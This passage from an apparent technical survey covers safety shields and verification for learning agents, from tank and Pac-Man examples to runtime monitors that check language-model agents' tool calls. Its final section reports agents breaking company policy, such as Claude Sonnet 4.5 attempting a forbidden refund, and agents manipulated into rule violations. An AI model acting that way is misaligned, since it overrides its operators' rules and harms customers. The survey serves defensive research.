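In the first 300 training games in the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but Pac-Man never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately adds to the problem. If one ghost approaches from each end of a corridor, Pac-Man can escape either one by moving away from it, so each risk is low on its own even though he can't escape both.

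The published figure therefore shows how large a problem an engineer can handle by simplifying it. It doesn't show that a program can solve an arbitrary game with billions of states and return a shield with a worst-case guarantee.

### Decision diagrams

Symbolic methods can sometimes handle a very large set of states without listing them. They encode each state as a string of bits and represent a set of states by a yes-or-no function of those bits. A binary decision diagram stores this function as a flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that would continue in the same way. The attractor computation can then work on entire sets, for example by combining the diagram of the marked states with a diagram of the possible moves.

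For the small tank, a state takes five bits: three for the level, one for the valve's position and one for the lock. A diagram with eight tests can describe the 17 winning states. For ten independent tanks, the program can chain ten such diagrams into one with 80 tests, which describes all 17¹⁰, or about 2 trillion, winning states. The finished shield is fast because checking a state takes at most 50 tests.

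The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. The small diagram tests all the bits of one tank before moving on to the next. If it instead tested the first level bit of every tank, then the second level bit of every tank, and so on, it would have to distinguish three cases for each tank after two rounds, and it would need more than 59,000 tests. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools use rules of thumb. SemML, which uses decision diagrams to translate formulas and to build circuits, has its own rules for choosing an order.

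Nobody can be sure in advance that a decision diagram will stay small. For some functions, such as the middle bit of a product of two numbers, it grows exponentially whatever the order of its variables. Probabilistic shields add to the problem because they must store a risk for every state and action instead of a yes or no, and states with different risks cannot share a branch. Pranger and Könighofer's shielding software still lists every state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods.

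### GR(1) instead of LTL

Restricting the specification to GR(1) avoids the doubly exponential translation. The engineer has already declared a variable for everything the controller must remember, so a tool can build the game directly from those variables.

This doesn't make a difficult requirement easy. For the code words, the engineer would have to declare one yes-or-no variable for each possible 5-bit word. That is 32 variables, which again gives 4.3 billion combinations. The advantage is that she can see how large the problem is while writing the specification.

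GR(1) also doesn't limit how quickly the number of environment states grows. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and thirty give about a billion. Solving time can be quadratic in the number of states, so ten more variables can make solving take about a million times longer. Tools such as slugs therefore combine GR(1) with decision diagrams.

### One shield for each component

For ten independent tanks, ten separate shields with 20 states each allow exactly the same actions as a single shield with 10 trillion states. If the tanks are identical, the engineer only has to compute one 20-state shield and copy it.

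Solving each tank's game separately stops working when the tanks share something. Suppose two of the small tanks share a pump that can fill only one at a time. When a tank's valve is closed, its shield allows the valve to open only at level 1, and requires it to open there. If both tanks fall to level 1 together, both valves have to open at once, which the pump does not allow. If one tank reaches level 1 first, the environment can choose to add no water to it while its valve is open, so that valve has to stay open until the other tank runs dry. No shield therefore exists for the pair, even though each tank has its own. A program would discover this only by solving the joint game, which has 400 states.

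In other cases the engineer can divide the shared resource in advance. Suppose the tanks have eight safe levels and an open valve always adds 1 or 2 units. The tanks can then take turns using the pump for two steps each. At the start of its turn, a tank opens its valve if the level is 4 or lower, and otherwise skips the turn:

- If it opens, the level rises by 2 to 4 units, then falls by at most 2 during the other tank's turn. Starting from level 1 to 4, it stays between 1 and 8.
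- If it skips, the level falls by at most 4 over both turns. Starting from level 5 to 8, it also stays between 1 and 8.

Each shield may now assume that the other tank keeps to the timetable, and must keep its own tank to it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to components. The tanks lose some freedom, because neither can use the pump during the other's turn, even when the other doesn't need it.

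In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling used assume-guarantee reasoning to construct a separate shield for each agent. This takes less computation because it never builds a joint model of all the agents. The method of Yang and Yoshida lacks this advantage because it derives the local shields from one for the whole group. They tested it with two or three agents on grids of at most 25 cells. Ten agents on 100 free cells can occupy about 6 × 10¹⁹ joint positions.

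### Dividing up a partly visible environment

Even in small environments, shields are hard to compute when the agent cannot see the exact state, because the shield must track sets of possible states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the problem by dividing the environment into regions and computing a shield for each. They divide most grids into quadrants. When another robot moves on the grid, this gives 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the robot's.

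Each part also includes the states just outside its border, which the computation treats as exits. While the agent runs, each shield tracks the possible states in its own part. If the agent could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow.

| Task | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | States in a part | Total time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
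| maze with traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 1 h 45 min | 101 | 25 min |
| maze with traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | over 27 h | 145 | 27 min |
| rover that must refuel | 4,609 | over 27 h | 1,235 | 14 min |
| escape from a faster robot | 10,368 | 25 min | 2,501 | 4 min |
| interception of a robot | 49,235 | over 27 h | 10,032 | 1 h 17 min |

The maze with 401 states took longer than the escape task with 10,368. The agent in the maze can tell only whether it has reached a trap or the exit, so there are a huge number of possible sets of positions it might be in.

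The model sizes that Carr and colleagues list show a smaller gain than their claim that the method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones. A single shield was feasible for up to 10,368 states. Among the models whose full size they list, the largest they handled in parts has 49,235 states, about five times as many.

The agents with divided shields never broke a safety rule. During training they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

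Carr and colleagues prove that no action allowed by all the shields leads to a forbidden state, but there may be no allowed action left after the agent crosses a border between parts. Suppose someone divides the small tank into levels 1 and 2 and levels 3 to 5. The lower shield treats every state above level 2 as an exit, so it allows the valve to open at level 2. The level may then rise to 4 with the valve locked open, and the upper shield has no safe action in that state. An engineer therefore has to check that each shield can keep the agent safe from every state in which it may enter that shield's part. Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand, and suggest that a program could look for regions with few connections between them.

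### Looking only a few steps ahead

A shield with bounded lookahead starts from the current state, explores what can happen in the next k steps, and blocks an action if the environment could force a failure within those steps. It does not compute the winning region, so its computation time depends on k and the number of possible moves, not on the size of the whole environment.

Giacobbe and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). Nobody has to write a model of a computer game for this method, because a program can save the game's state, try different moves and go back. But the number of move sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. An Atari joystick has 18 possible inputs, so looking 5 steps ahead can mean trying 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences.

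How far ahead a shield must look depends on how many steps can pass between a mistake that lets the environment force a failure and the failure itself. In the tank with safe levels 1 to 5, two steps are enough, because the backward computation stopped after one round. With safe levels 1 to 4, the environment needs up to five steps to force a failure, so a shield that looks four steps ahead would treat the starting state at level 4 as safe, although no controller can keep that tank safe forever. Looking k steps ahead guarantees lasting safety only if someone can prove that k steps are always enough, or if every allowed action ends in a state from which a trusted backup controller can take over.

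An online shield, as in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), does this computation while the agent is running, and only for states the agent approaches. In the largest Pac-Man maze, doing all 269,426 computations in advance took 19,941 seconds (over five hours) on one processor core, or about 0.07 seconds each. A program could do the few it needs for the next decision in less than a second. That is fast enough for a warehouse robot choosing a corridor, but too slow for a controller that acts a hundred times per second.

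An online computation may not finish in time, so the engineer has to set a time limit and define a safe action, such as waiting, to use if time runs out. She also cannot find out before deployment whether some reachable state has no safe action.

### Estimating the size in advance

An engineer can often tell whether a problem is within reach before writing any software:

1. List the quantities that affect safety and multiply their numbers of possible values. Include anything the rules require the shield to remember, such as the lock on the valve.
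2. Multiply the result by the typical number of outcomes per state, counting every action and every response of the environment. At 8 bytes per outcome, a billion outcomes take 8 GB of memory.
3. If the agent cannot see everything, count how many states look the same to it. A group of k such states has up to 2ᵏ − 1 sets that the shield may have to track.
4. If the result is too large, check which quantities influence each other. Those that do not can have separate shields.

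For example, suppose a delivery drone flies in a space of 20 × 20 × 5 cells, its battery has 50 levels, and one other drone shares the space. The model has 2,000 × 50 × 2,000 = 200 million states. If each drone can hover or move in six directions, each state has 49 outcomes. Storing all 9.8 billion outcomes would take 78 GB. A large server could handle this, but a third drone would multiply the number of outcomes by 14,000.

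Leaving out the battery reduces the original problem to 196 million outcomes, or 1.6 GB, which fits on a laptop. The engineer would then need a separate shield for the battery, and the two shields could conflict when the only way home passes close to the other drone. One way to prevent this is for the battery shield to send the drone home early enough to allow for the longest detour.

For specifications in full LTL, the length of the formula is a poor guide to how much computation is needed, and even the number of states can be misleading, as it was for the hardware shields described earlier. Trying smaller versions of the problem is more informative, though extrapolating from them is risky. For the maze with traps, the time to compute a single shield rose from 18 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid to 598 seconds on a 10 × 10 grid. At that rate, a 16 × 16 grid would have taken about 250 days, but it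 took less than two hours.

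## Verifying the trained network directly

Sometimes an engineer has to examine the network itself because a shield would be too slow for the hardware, or would interfere so often that the agent could not do its job. A shield also only enforces rules, so a blood bank that wants to know how often its ordering network will let stocks run out has to analyse the network's behaviour.

### Bounding the output and splitting into cases

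A network verifier is a program that determines whether any input from a given set makes a trained network with fixed weights produce a forbidden output. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem with a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that describes the forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true, where N(x) is the network's output. If no such input exists, the network behaves correctly on the whole set.

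Suppose a tiny network controls the small tank while the valve is closed and free to switch. Its inputs are the level x and a number p between 0 and 1 that measures how cheap electricity is. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, 3 − x + p)

h₂ = max(0, x + p − 2)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1.5

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The valve opens if y is above 0. According to the solved game, it must open at level 1 and stay closed at levels 2 to 5. At level 1, y = 0.5 + p, so the valve opens. For the other levels, the verifier has to show that y is at most 0 for every x from 2 to 5 and every p from 0 to 1.

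The simplest method computes a range for each neuron. Here 3 − x + p lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ is at most 2. Since h₂ is at least 0, the output is at most 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is not low enough. The bound is too high because h₁ can reach 2 only if p = 1, while h₂ can be 0 only if p = 0.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases:

- If 3 − x + p is at least 0, then h₁ equals it. Since x + p − 2 is never negative for these inputs, y = (3 − x + p) − (x + p − 2) − 1.5 = 3.5 − 2x, which is at most −0.5.
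- If 3 − x + p is negative, then h₁ = 0 and y is at most −1.5.

This proves the rule. If the last constant in the network were −0.5 instead of −1.5, the first case would give y = 4.5 − 2x. At level 2, y would be 0.5, so the verifier would return level 2 as a counterexample.

Every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. To split into cases as rarely as possible, fast verifiers replace the ReLU function with a straight line above it, which for z between −2 and 2 is z/2 + 1. In the example this gives y ≤ 3 − 1.5x − 0.5p, which is never above 0, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

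### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first computed a large table of advisories from a Markov decision process, then compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft. The resulting advisory is either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

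In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checks originally took between seconds and days per query, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now solve all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved that the property holds in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

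The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of tools that had been in development for years. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Some networks remain difficult to verify. The best tool solved 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers trained for robustness. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. Corsi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify large language models at all.

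The verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools that report that no counterexample exists do not yet have to supply a checkable proof. Many of the tools' algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers.

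### One decision or a whole flight

The ACAS Xu properties concern single decisions. An aircraft that turns whenever another is straight ahead may still collide, because it may turn too late or the network may change its advisory a second later. To rule out collisions, an analysis has to cover the closed loop, in which each decision changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next decision.

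Bak and Tran analysed this loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so that they could run the network on every possible rounded input. Their algorithm starts from all collisions and works backwards, one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads towards the collision. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, it has found a complete path to a collision.

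The algorithm resembles the backward computation for a safety game, except that the network already fixes the controller's moves. It found paths to collision in the rounded system, and with a finer grid Bak and Tran also found collisions in the original system without rounding. They proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range of speeds of the controlled aircraft. That proof covers the networks together with the rounding and the idealized flight model, so an engineer who relies on it has to keep the rounding in the real system.

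Other tools work forwards and compute a set that contains every state the loop could reach. Each step makes this set slightly too large, and the errors add up. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this limits the guarantees in practice to a few seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

### Control envelopes

If a verifier proves that the network always chooses an action allowed by the tank's solved game, the tank is guaranteed to stay safe indefinitely without a shield. The proof for the two-neuron example covers the states in which the valve is closed and free. The states with an open valve need a similar check.

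For cars and aircraft, a control envelope can replace the solved game. An envelope is a set of conditions under which each action is safe, and an engineer proves it correct with a theorem prover instead of dividing space into cells. Suppose a car approaches the one in front at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes one decision per second. Braking takes 10 metres, and coasting for a second first adds another 10, so coasting is safe only if the gap is more than 20 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires a gap of more than 25.4 metres, because the car covers 11 metres in that second and needs 14.4 to brake from the higher speed. The theorem prover KeYmaera X, whose logic handles the differential equations of continuous motion directly, can check that a car that always obeys such conditions never crashes, however long the trip.

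A method called ModelPlex turns the proved envelope into a formula that a program can evaluate quickly while the car drives. Fulton and Platzer used such formulas in 2018 as a shield for a learning agent. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer instead prove in advance that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state covered by the safety proof. The envelope's safety then carries over to the network.

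The formulas contain products such as the square of the speed, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore divide each query into simpler ones, use linear approximations, and apply exact reasoning where the approximations yield a possible counterexample. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advisories, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In the unsafe scenarios, they found all the regions that contain counterexamples.

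The theorem is about the network in a loop with the differential equations, so it assumes that the equations describe the real vehicle and the sensors are accurate. Mitsch recommends checking these assumptions with monitors while the system runs. He also proposes using the formula during training by rewarding the agent for keeping a larger safety margin, so the finished network is more likely to pass the check.

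### Shielding only where verification fails

Trained networks rarely pass such checks on every input. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 test runs, but for each agent a verifier found inputs on which it would act unsafely.

A full shield prevented all collisions but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore turn the shield on only where the network has not passed verification:

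1. A fast sampling program divides the network's inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not.
2. The verifier Marabou checks the regions that look safe and reclassifies any that contain a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
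4. A solver can compress the list of regions into a short formula. The experiments left this step out because it made the lookup slightly slower.
5. While the agent runs, a program checks whether the current input is in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it is.

Each row of the table covers five agents, and the computing times are multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Steps with the shield on | Time with full shield | Time with guided shield |
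|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 | 13–22 |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 | 1.5–3.6 |

Preparing each agent took about two hours, mostly for verification, and any change to the network means repeating the process. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

Even with the guided shield, agents in Particle World needed at least 13 times as much computing time as unshielded agents. Only shields that reason about continuous numbers at every step add this much. A shield that only consults a table, like the small tank's, adds almost no computing time.

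The verified property also has to match the shield's condition. A verifier that checked only one step ahead would pass a network that opens the tank's valve at level 2, so the shield would stay off when it is needed.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is another way to prove safety for unlimited time by checking single steps. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

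- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 in one state, it is also at most 0 in the next.

Suppose a controller halves a boat's distance from its course at each step, and the wind then moves the boat by up to 1 metre. If the boat starts on course and is unsafe when more than 3 metres away, B = distance − 2 is a certificate. When the boat is at most 2 metres from its course, the controller brings it to within 1 metre, and the wind can then push it at most 2 metres away.

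For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to act as B and then verify the three conditions. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 queries of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved them all, proving six certificates and refuting six. The benchmark's designers made this possible by combining the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into a single network. A successful proof therefore covers that policy under those equations, within a bounded set of states. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, for continuous time, nobody had scaled the approach beyond simple linear control functions.

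In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues search a trained policy for unsafe regions, then build a barrier function that corrects a simulated aquatic drone's actions to keep it out of them. Collisions fell from 11% of runs to none. Because the search relies on sampling, the guarantee that it has found the unsafe regions is only probabilistic.

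### Replacing or guarding the network with a small program

An engineer can also train a small program to imitate the network and verify the program instead. The proof then applies only to the program, not to the network. Zhu and colleagues did this with a method known as VRL, described in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their programs are linear formulas, which are easy to verify but usually control less well than neural networks. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that a robot with a linear controller may be able to stand but not to walk as well as one with a neural network.

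VRL therefore keeps the network and uses the linear program as a backup, as in the Simplex architecture. At each step it predicts the next state and evaluates a barrier certificate at that state. If the value is above 0, the program takes over. The certificates are long polynomials, which take time to evaluate and cause many unnecessary interventions.

Aegis, the method of Shi and colleagues, replaces the certificate with a simple comparison. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, its shield first computes a safe command:

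K = −1.913η + 0.989ω

If the network's command differs from K by more than 0.22, the shield sends K instead. In tests on eight control systems, VRL's shields added 2.2 times as much computing time, used 3.9 times as much memory and intervened 1.5 times as often as shields of this kind. An average of 7.9% of runs broke a safety rule without a shield, but none of the 1,000 runs per system did with either type.

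Shi and colleagues prove that the linear formula keeps a *linearized* model of the system safe if it controls the system alone from a permitted starting state. This is weaker than their conclusion that the systems stay safe "at all times". The proof does not cover runs in which the network first moves the system somewhere else and the formula then takes over. An optimization program chose the threshold of 0.22 by counting violations and interventions in simulations. The evidence for the complete shield is therefore the 1,000 runs, which show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of runs under the same conditions would fail.

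### Model checking the policy with its environment

If the environment has a finite model with known probabilities, a program can calculate exactly how often a trained policy will fail. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a network that orders blood platelets, which expire after five days. The model describes the day of the week, the age of the stock, pending orders and random demand. The program starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its order, adds every state that could follow, and repeats for each new state. Because the network picks one order in each state, only random transitions remain, and the result is a Markov chain. A standard model checker can then compute the probability of any event in it.

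The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the network can reach only 5,209 of those relevant to a stockout. The stock has a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days. In about half of these cases, a single day's demand empties a stock that had never fallen below five units, so the staff would have no warning.

The result applies to one fixed network in a model built from the demand at a single Dutch blood bank. The analysis does not depend on how many neurons the network has, because the program only runs the network and never examines its weights. It also does not make the network safer. Gross computed the best possible policy from the full model, and its stockout probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, some hundred million times lower than the network's 2.9%. With a larger model, computing the best policy would become infeasible before analysing the network did, and an engineer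 could no longer tell how far the network is from the best achievable stockout probability.

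## Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. It has a list of tools, such as "look up a customer", "send an email" or "issue a refund". To use one, it writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments. A program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next call. An enforcer can sit between the model and the tools and check each call before it runs.

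The tank's controller had two actions and 20 states. A language-model agent has infinitely many actions, because a tool call can contain any text. Its environment is a computer system with databases that other people also change, and nobody has listed everything the system can do. Many rules also depend on what a text means, such as whether an email contains customer data.

Putting rules in a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, the model tried to issue it. Retraining the model is often impossible. Defence staffs, for example, buy models as finished components that the vendor updates on its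 own schedule (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

### One rule and five tool calls

Take the rule "never send customer data outside before approval". It needs two yes-or-no facts about each call. "Send" is true if the call sends customer data to someone outside the company. "Approve" is true if the call asks a manager for approval and the manager agrees. In LTL the rule is

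¬send W approve

The weak until is the right operator, because a session in which nobody approves and the agent sends nothing breaks no rule. An automaton for this formula has three states, and the table gives the next state for each kind of call:

| State | Call with "send" | Call with "approve" | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | violated | approved | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
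| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The monitor blocks any call that would lead to "violated". Here it checks a sequence of five calls:

| Call | What the agent proposes | Fact | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up customer 17 | – | waiting | allow | waiting |
| 2 | email the record to a colleague | – | waiting | allow | waiting |
| 3 | email the record to a delivery firm | send | waiting | block | waiting |
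| 4 | ask the manager, who agrees | approve | waiting | allow | approved |
| 5 | email the record to the delivery firm | send | approved | allow | approved |

After call 3 the automaton stays in "waiting" because the blocked email never went out. In call 4 the monitor has to let the request through before the manager answers, and it updates the state when the answer arrives. If the manager had refused, the monitor would have blocked call 5.

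The formula is weaker than the engineer probably intended, because one approval for customer 17 also permits the agent to send every other customer's data. She can fix this by running a separate copy of the automaton for each customer. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a travel-booking example, where the agent must check the distance of a trip before booking it. Checking the route from Toronto to Chicago does not permit the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal. As with independent tanks, the copies need no joint automaton.

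### When a monitor needs a model of the tools

For this rule, the monitor already does everything a shield could do. In the "waiting" state the agent can always avoid a violation by not sending anything, so the monitor never has to look ahead, and it needs no information about what the tools do.

Suppose an agent may copy customer data to a shared folder but must delete the copy before the session ends. Deleting it requires a manager's permission, which the manager may refuse. A monitor that has only the rules allows the copy, because the agent could still get permission and delete it. If the manager then refuses, the agent can no longer obey the rule. A shield that solves a game treats the refusal as a possible move by the environment, so it blocks the copy until the agent has permission. Allowing the copy before then is the same mistake as opening the tank's valve at level 2, and avoiding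 it requires a model of the answers each tool can give.

Such a model is hard to write for a real computer system. A tool may time out or finish only part of an operation, and a colleague may delete the folder in the meantime. If an engineer cautiously assumes that any tool may fail at any time, the agent can't be sure of ever deleting anything, and the shield would have to forbid copying altogether.

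### Checking the rules without a game

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment (trigger) and the amount is above a limit (condition), the program asks the user to confirm (response). The rules can refer to earlier calls. AgentSpec checks the rules directly and doesn't solve a game. The paper applies it to agents that write code or control robots, and to self-driving cars.

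Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks whether the session can still satisfy the rules after a proposed tool call. It adds the call to the session record, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a solver. If no continuation satisfies the rules, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the faulty tool name or argument, which saves up to half of the output text. With a commercial model, it has to prompt the model again.

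Agent-C can also query the shop's database to compare the refund's destination with the order's original payment method. This partly replaces a model of the environment, because Agent-C doesn't have to predict the current state. It can't look up the tools' future answers, however, and it accepts a call if *some* answers would lead to a good ending, so it would allow the copy to the shared folder. Its guarantee covers every session that ends normally, but a session can also end in an error state with a duty unfulfilled.

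Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an action follows rules written in English. The agent in this table is Qwen3-32B:

| Enforcement | Shop: obeyed the rules | Shop: also completed the task | Airline: obeyed the rules | Airline: also completed the task |
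|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

Agent-C's soundness theorem predicts its 100% compliance, so the more informative result is that the agent completed no fewer tasks under enforcement. The same was true of stronger models. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from obeying the shop's rules in 93% of tasks to 100%, and from completing 77% of tasks within the rules to 80%. In 17 further shop tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, the model caused the intended harm in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With DynaGuard, the agent still broke a rule in 23% of shop tasks and completed fewer tasks than with no enforcement.

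The checks added about 44% to the time per task with Qwen3-32B, from 333 to 480 seconds.

Other researchers have tried to automate writing such checks. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a system that compiles policy documents into code that runs before each tool call. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines existing rules using records of agents' actions, with the same kind of logical learning that Georgescu and colleagues used to repair specifications.

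### Commercial policy engines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) supports rules about sequences of calls in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, engineers write these rules in a language called Dogwood. Each rule permits or forbids a call, and its "temporal" block sets conditions on the rest of the session. In an example from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the agent may transfer money only if it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes.

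This rule depends only on past events, so the engine needs a record of the session and a clock but no model of the bank. The account number, the result of the identity check and the time are all structured data, so no language model has to interpret them. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists other uses, including a cap on the total money at risk in a session and human approval for expensive actions. The engine runs in a gateway outside the agent's code, which meets Schneider's condition that the program must not be able to tamper with its monitor.

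Holistic AI sells a different kind of engine, described in its *Runtime Agentic Enforcement*. Monitoring models give each action a confidence score between 0 and 1. The engine logs the action if the score exceeds one threshold and blocks it if the score exceeds a higher one. Customers set both thresholds. Lowering the blocking threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless actions, and no setting offers the kind of guarantee that the 15-minute rule does.

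### Solving a game for a company manual

MENTOR, by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, comes closest to the shields in earlier sections. A language model translates a company manual, such as the rules for booking business trips, into LTL formulas and into conditions on the arguments of tool calls. A program then builds a game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks its result. Solving the game produces a strategy template, which marks the calls in each state that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that would bring the agent closer to finishing a duty. A solver checks the arguments separately, since they can be any text or number.

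Liveness rules are easier to enforce on language-model agents because their sessions end. "Eventually book the trip" becomes "book the trip before the session ends", so MENTOR can block the agent from finishing until it has booked the trip. In the main experiments, MENTOR stopped blocking after 25 calls. Some limit is necessary because an airline may reject every booking.

When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a call it would allow. Without this guidance, agents often get stuck. In one task, a user without an urgent reason asked for business class on a short flight, which the manual forbids. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread a rule about asking the user for confirmation.

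Anand and colleagues compared these systems in four domains. They also included Progent, in which a language model updates the rules on permitted arguments during the session. The table gives the share of successful runs, averaged over the domains:

| Agent | No enforcement | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 47% | 37% | 47% | 56% | 72% |
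| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 62% | 45% | 59% | 65% | 68% |

The small model with MENTOR outperformed the large model without enforcement. MENTOR helped the large model much less, and in two of the four domains the large model did slightly better with AgentSpec than with MENTOR. The AgentSpec rules in this test came from MENTOR's translation procedure, so the comparison mostly concerns what happens after someone has written good rules.

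With open-weight models, MENTOR can also intervene as the agent generates text. It sets the probability of forbidden text to zero, like an action mask, and raises the probability of text that leads to a useful call. This is harder than masking an action in a game because different tool names can begin with the same letters, as "book_flight" and "book_train" do. MENTOR can block a piece of text only if every tool name it could lead to is forbidden. This method helped Llama 3.1, a weak model that often did not follow written advice.

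### Asking another model to judge

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also uses rules written in LTL, but it doesn't solve a game. GPT-4o extracts the rules from policy documents. When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the relevant rules and uses language models and other tools to establish facts such as whether a message contains private information. A program then checks each rule against these facts.

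ShieldAgent makes its final decision using a weighted sum, in which each rule has a weight learned from examples. It allows an action if acting scores well enough compared with not acting. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some of the extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many harmless actions. As a result, an action can break a correct rule and still be allowed.

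They tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of a web agent, some of which they had manipulated into breaking rules. GuardAgent, one of the alternatives, is a language model that writes and runs a small checking program. These figures are averages over the two kinds of manipulation:

| Judge | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Broken rules missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once about the whole policy | 7.1% | 68.5% |
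| GPT-4o, asked about each rule | 16.6% | 28.0% |
| GuardAgent | 12.5% | 37.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.8% | 9.9% |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four, but a false-alarm rate of 4.8% is high when violations are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and ten of them break a rule. ShieldAgent would catch about nine of those and raise about 480 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be wrong.

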